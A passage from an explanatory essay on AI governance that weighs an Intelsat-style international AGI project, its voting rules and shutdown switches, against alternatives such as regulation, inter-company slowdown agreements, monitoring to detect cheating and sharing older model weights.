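Forethought, which published Davidson and Hadshar's analysis, later published a more favourable view of centralised development, provided that no single country is in charge. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively supports a joint project modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation for satellite communications. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would ban training frontier AI models outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop AGI.

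The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Decisions about the AI's goals or about releasing a model would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders so that no country could run one alone.

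This partly answers Davidson and Hadshar's question about what would stop a project from ignoring its own rules, because the other founders could physically interfere. But giving nine governments access to the switches would also give spies and saboteurs nine governments to target. The proposal concedes that more participants could make security harder and that bureaucracy could slow the project. It would encourage China to join, but admits that China would be more likely to join a project led by the United Nations.

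The United States may have reasons to share control, though they aren't obvious. Forethought points out that the country needs other countries' talent and equipment, and that they could refuse to supply chipmaking machines. Some might threaten cyberattacks or war if the United States went ahead alone. Such threats seem unlikely now, but could become more credible if governments believed that the first country to reach AGI could soon dominate them.

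### Could several projects have the same benefits?

Governments could get some of the safety benefits without merging the projects. They could provide strong security for every frontier developer, or require developers to meet a high security standard themselves, although inspectors might find it hard to verify compliance. They could also require developers to get a public body's approval before trying to train a much more capable model.

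The commenter thought that such strict regulation would amount to centralisation. Davidson disagreed, because the regulation would still leave several organisations with powerful AI. A regulator that can stop five companies has a lot of power, but it doesn't own their models, and the companies can compete for customers and expose each other's misconduct.

Agreements between companies are harder to arrange. On 12 September 2026, leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within about nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the desire for profit and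 opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

An agreement between companies to slow down also faces a legal obstacle. Six days after the announcements, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies, claiming that such an agreement breaks antitrust law and gives customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

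Any agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. Abraham and colleagues show that two countries can keep an agreement for a long time if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, if both earn more in the meantime by being careful than they would by racing, and if each would respond to cheating by racing from then on. That threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing. Tan warns that monitoring could make matters worse near the end of the race, because a developer who learned that its rival was almost ready might rush to launch an unsafe AI first. Tan recommends combining monitoring with a promise to share the winnings.

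Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the leader could be required to share while the race is still going on, for example by offering cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or by selling rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. Such a model would be about a year behind the leader's best if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. Selling weights would limit how far rivals could fall behind, but each sale would also give thieves another place to steal them from.

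Pooled computing power is the hardest benefit to get without a merger. Companies could share chips for safety research, but they would want to keep most of them for their own models. A merged project could use them all to build a larger lead over China, then use the extra time to proceed more cautiously. Whether this is worth the concentration of power depends on how China responds. If China merged its own projects and kept pace, the West would have lost the competition between its developers without gaining any extra time.
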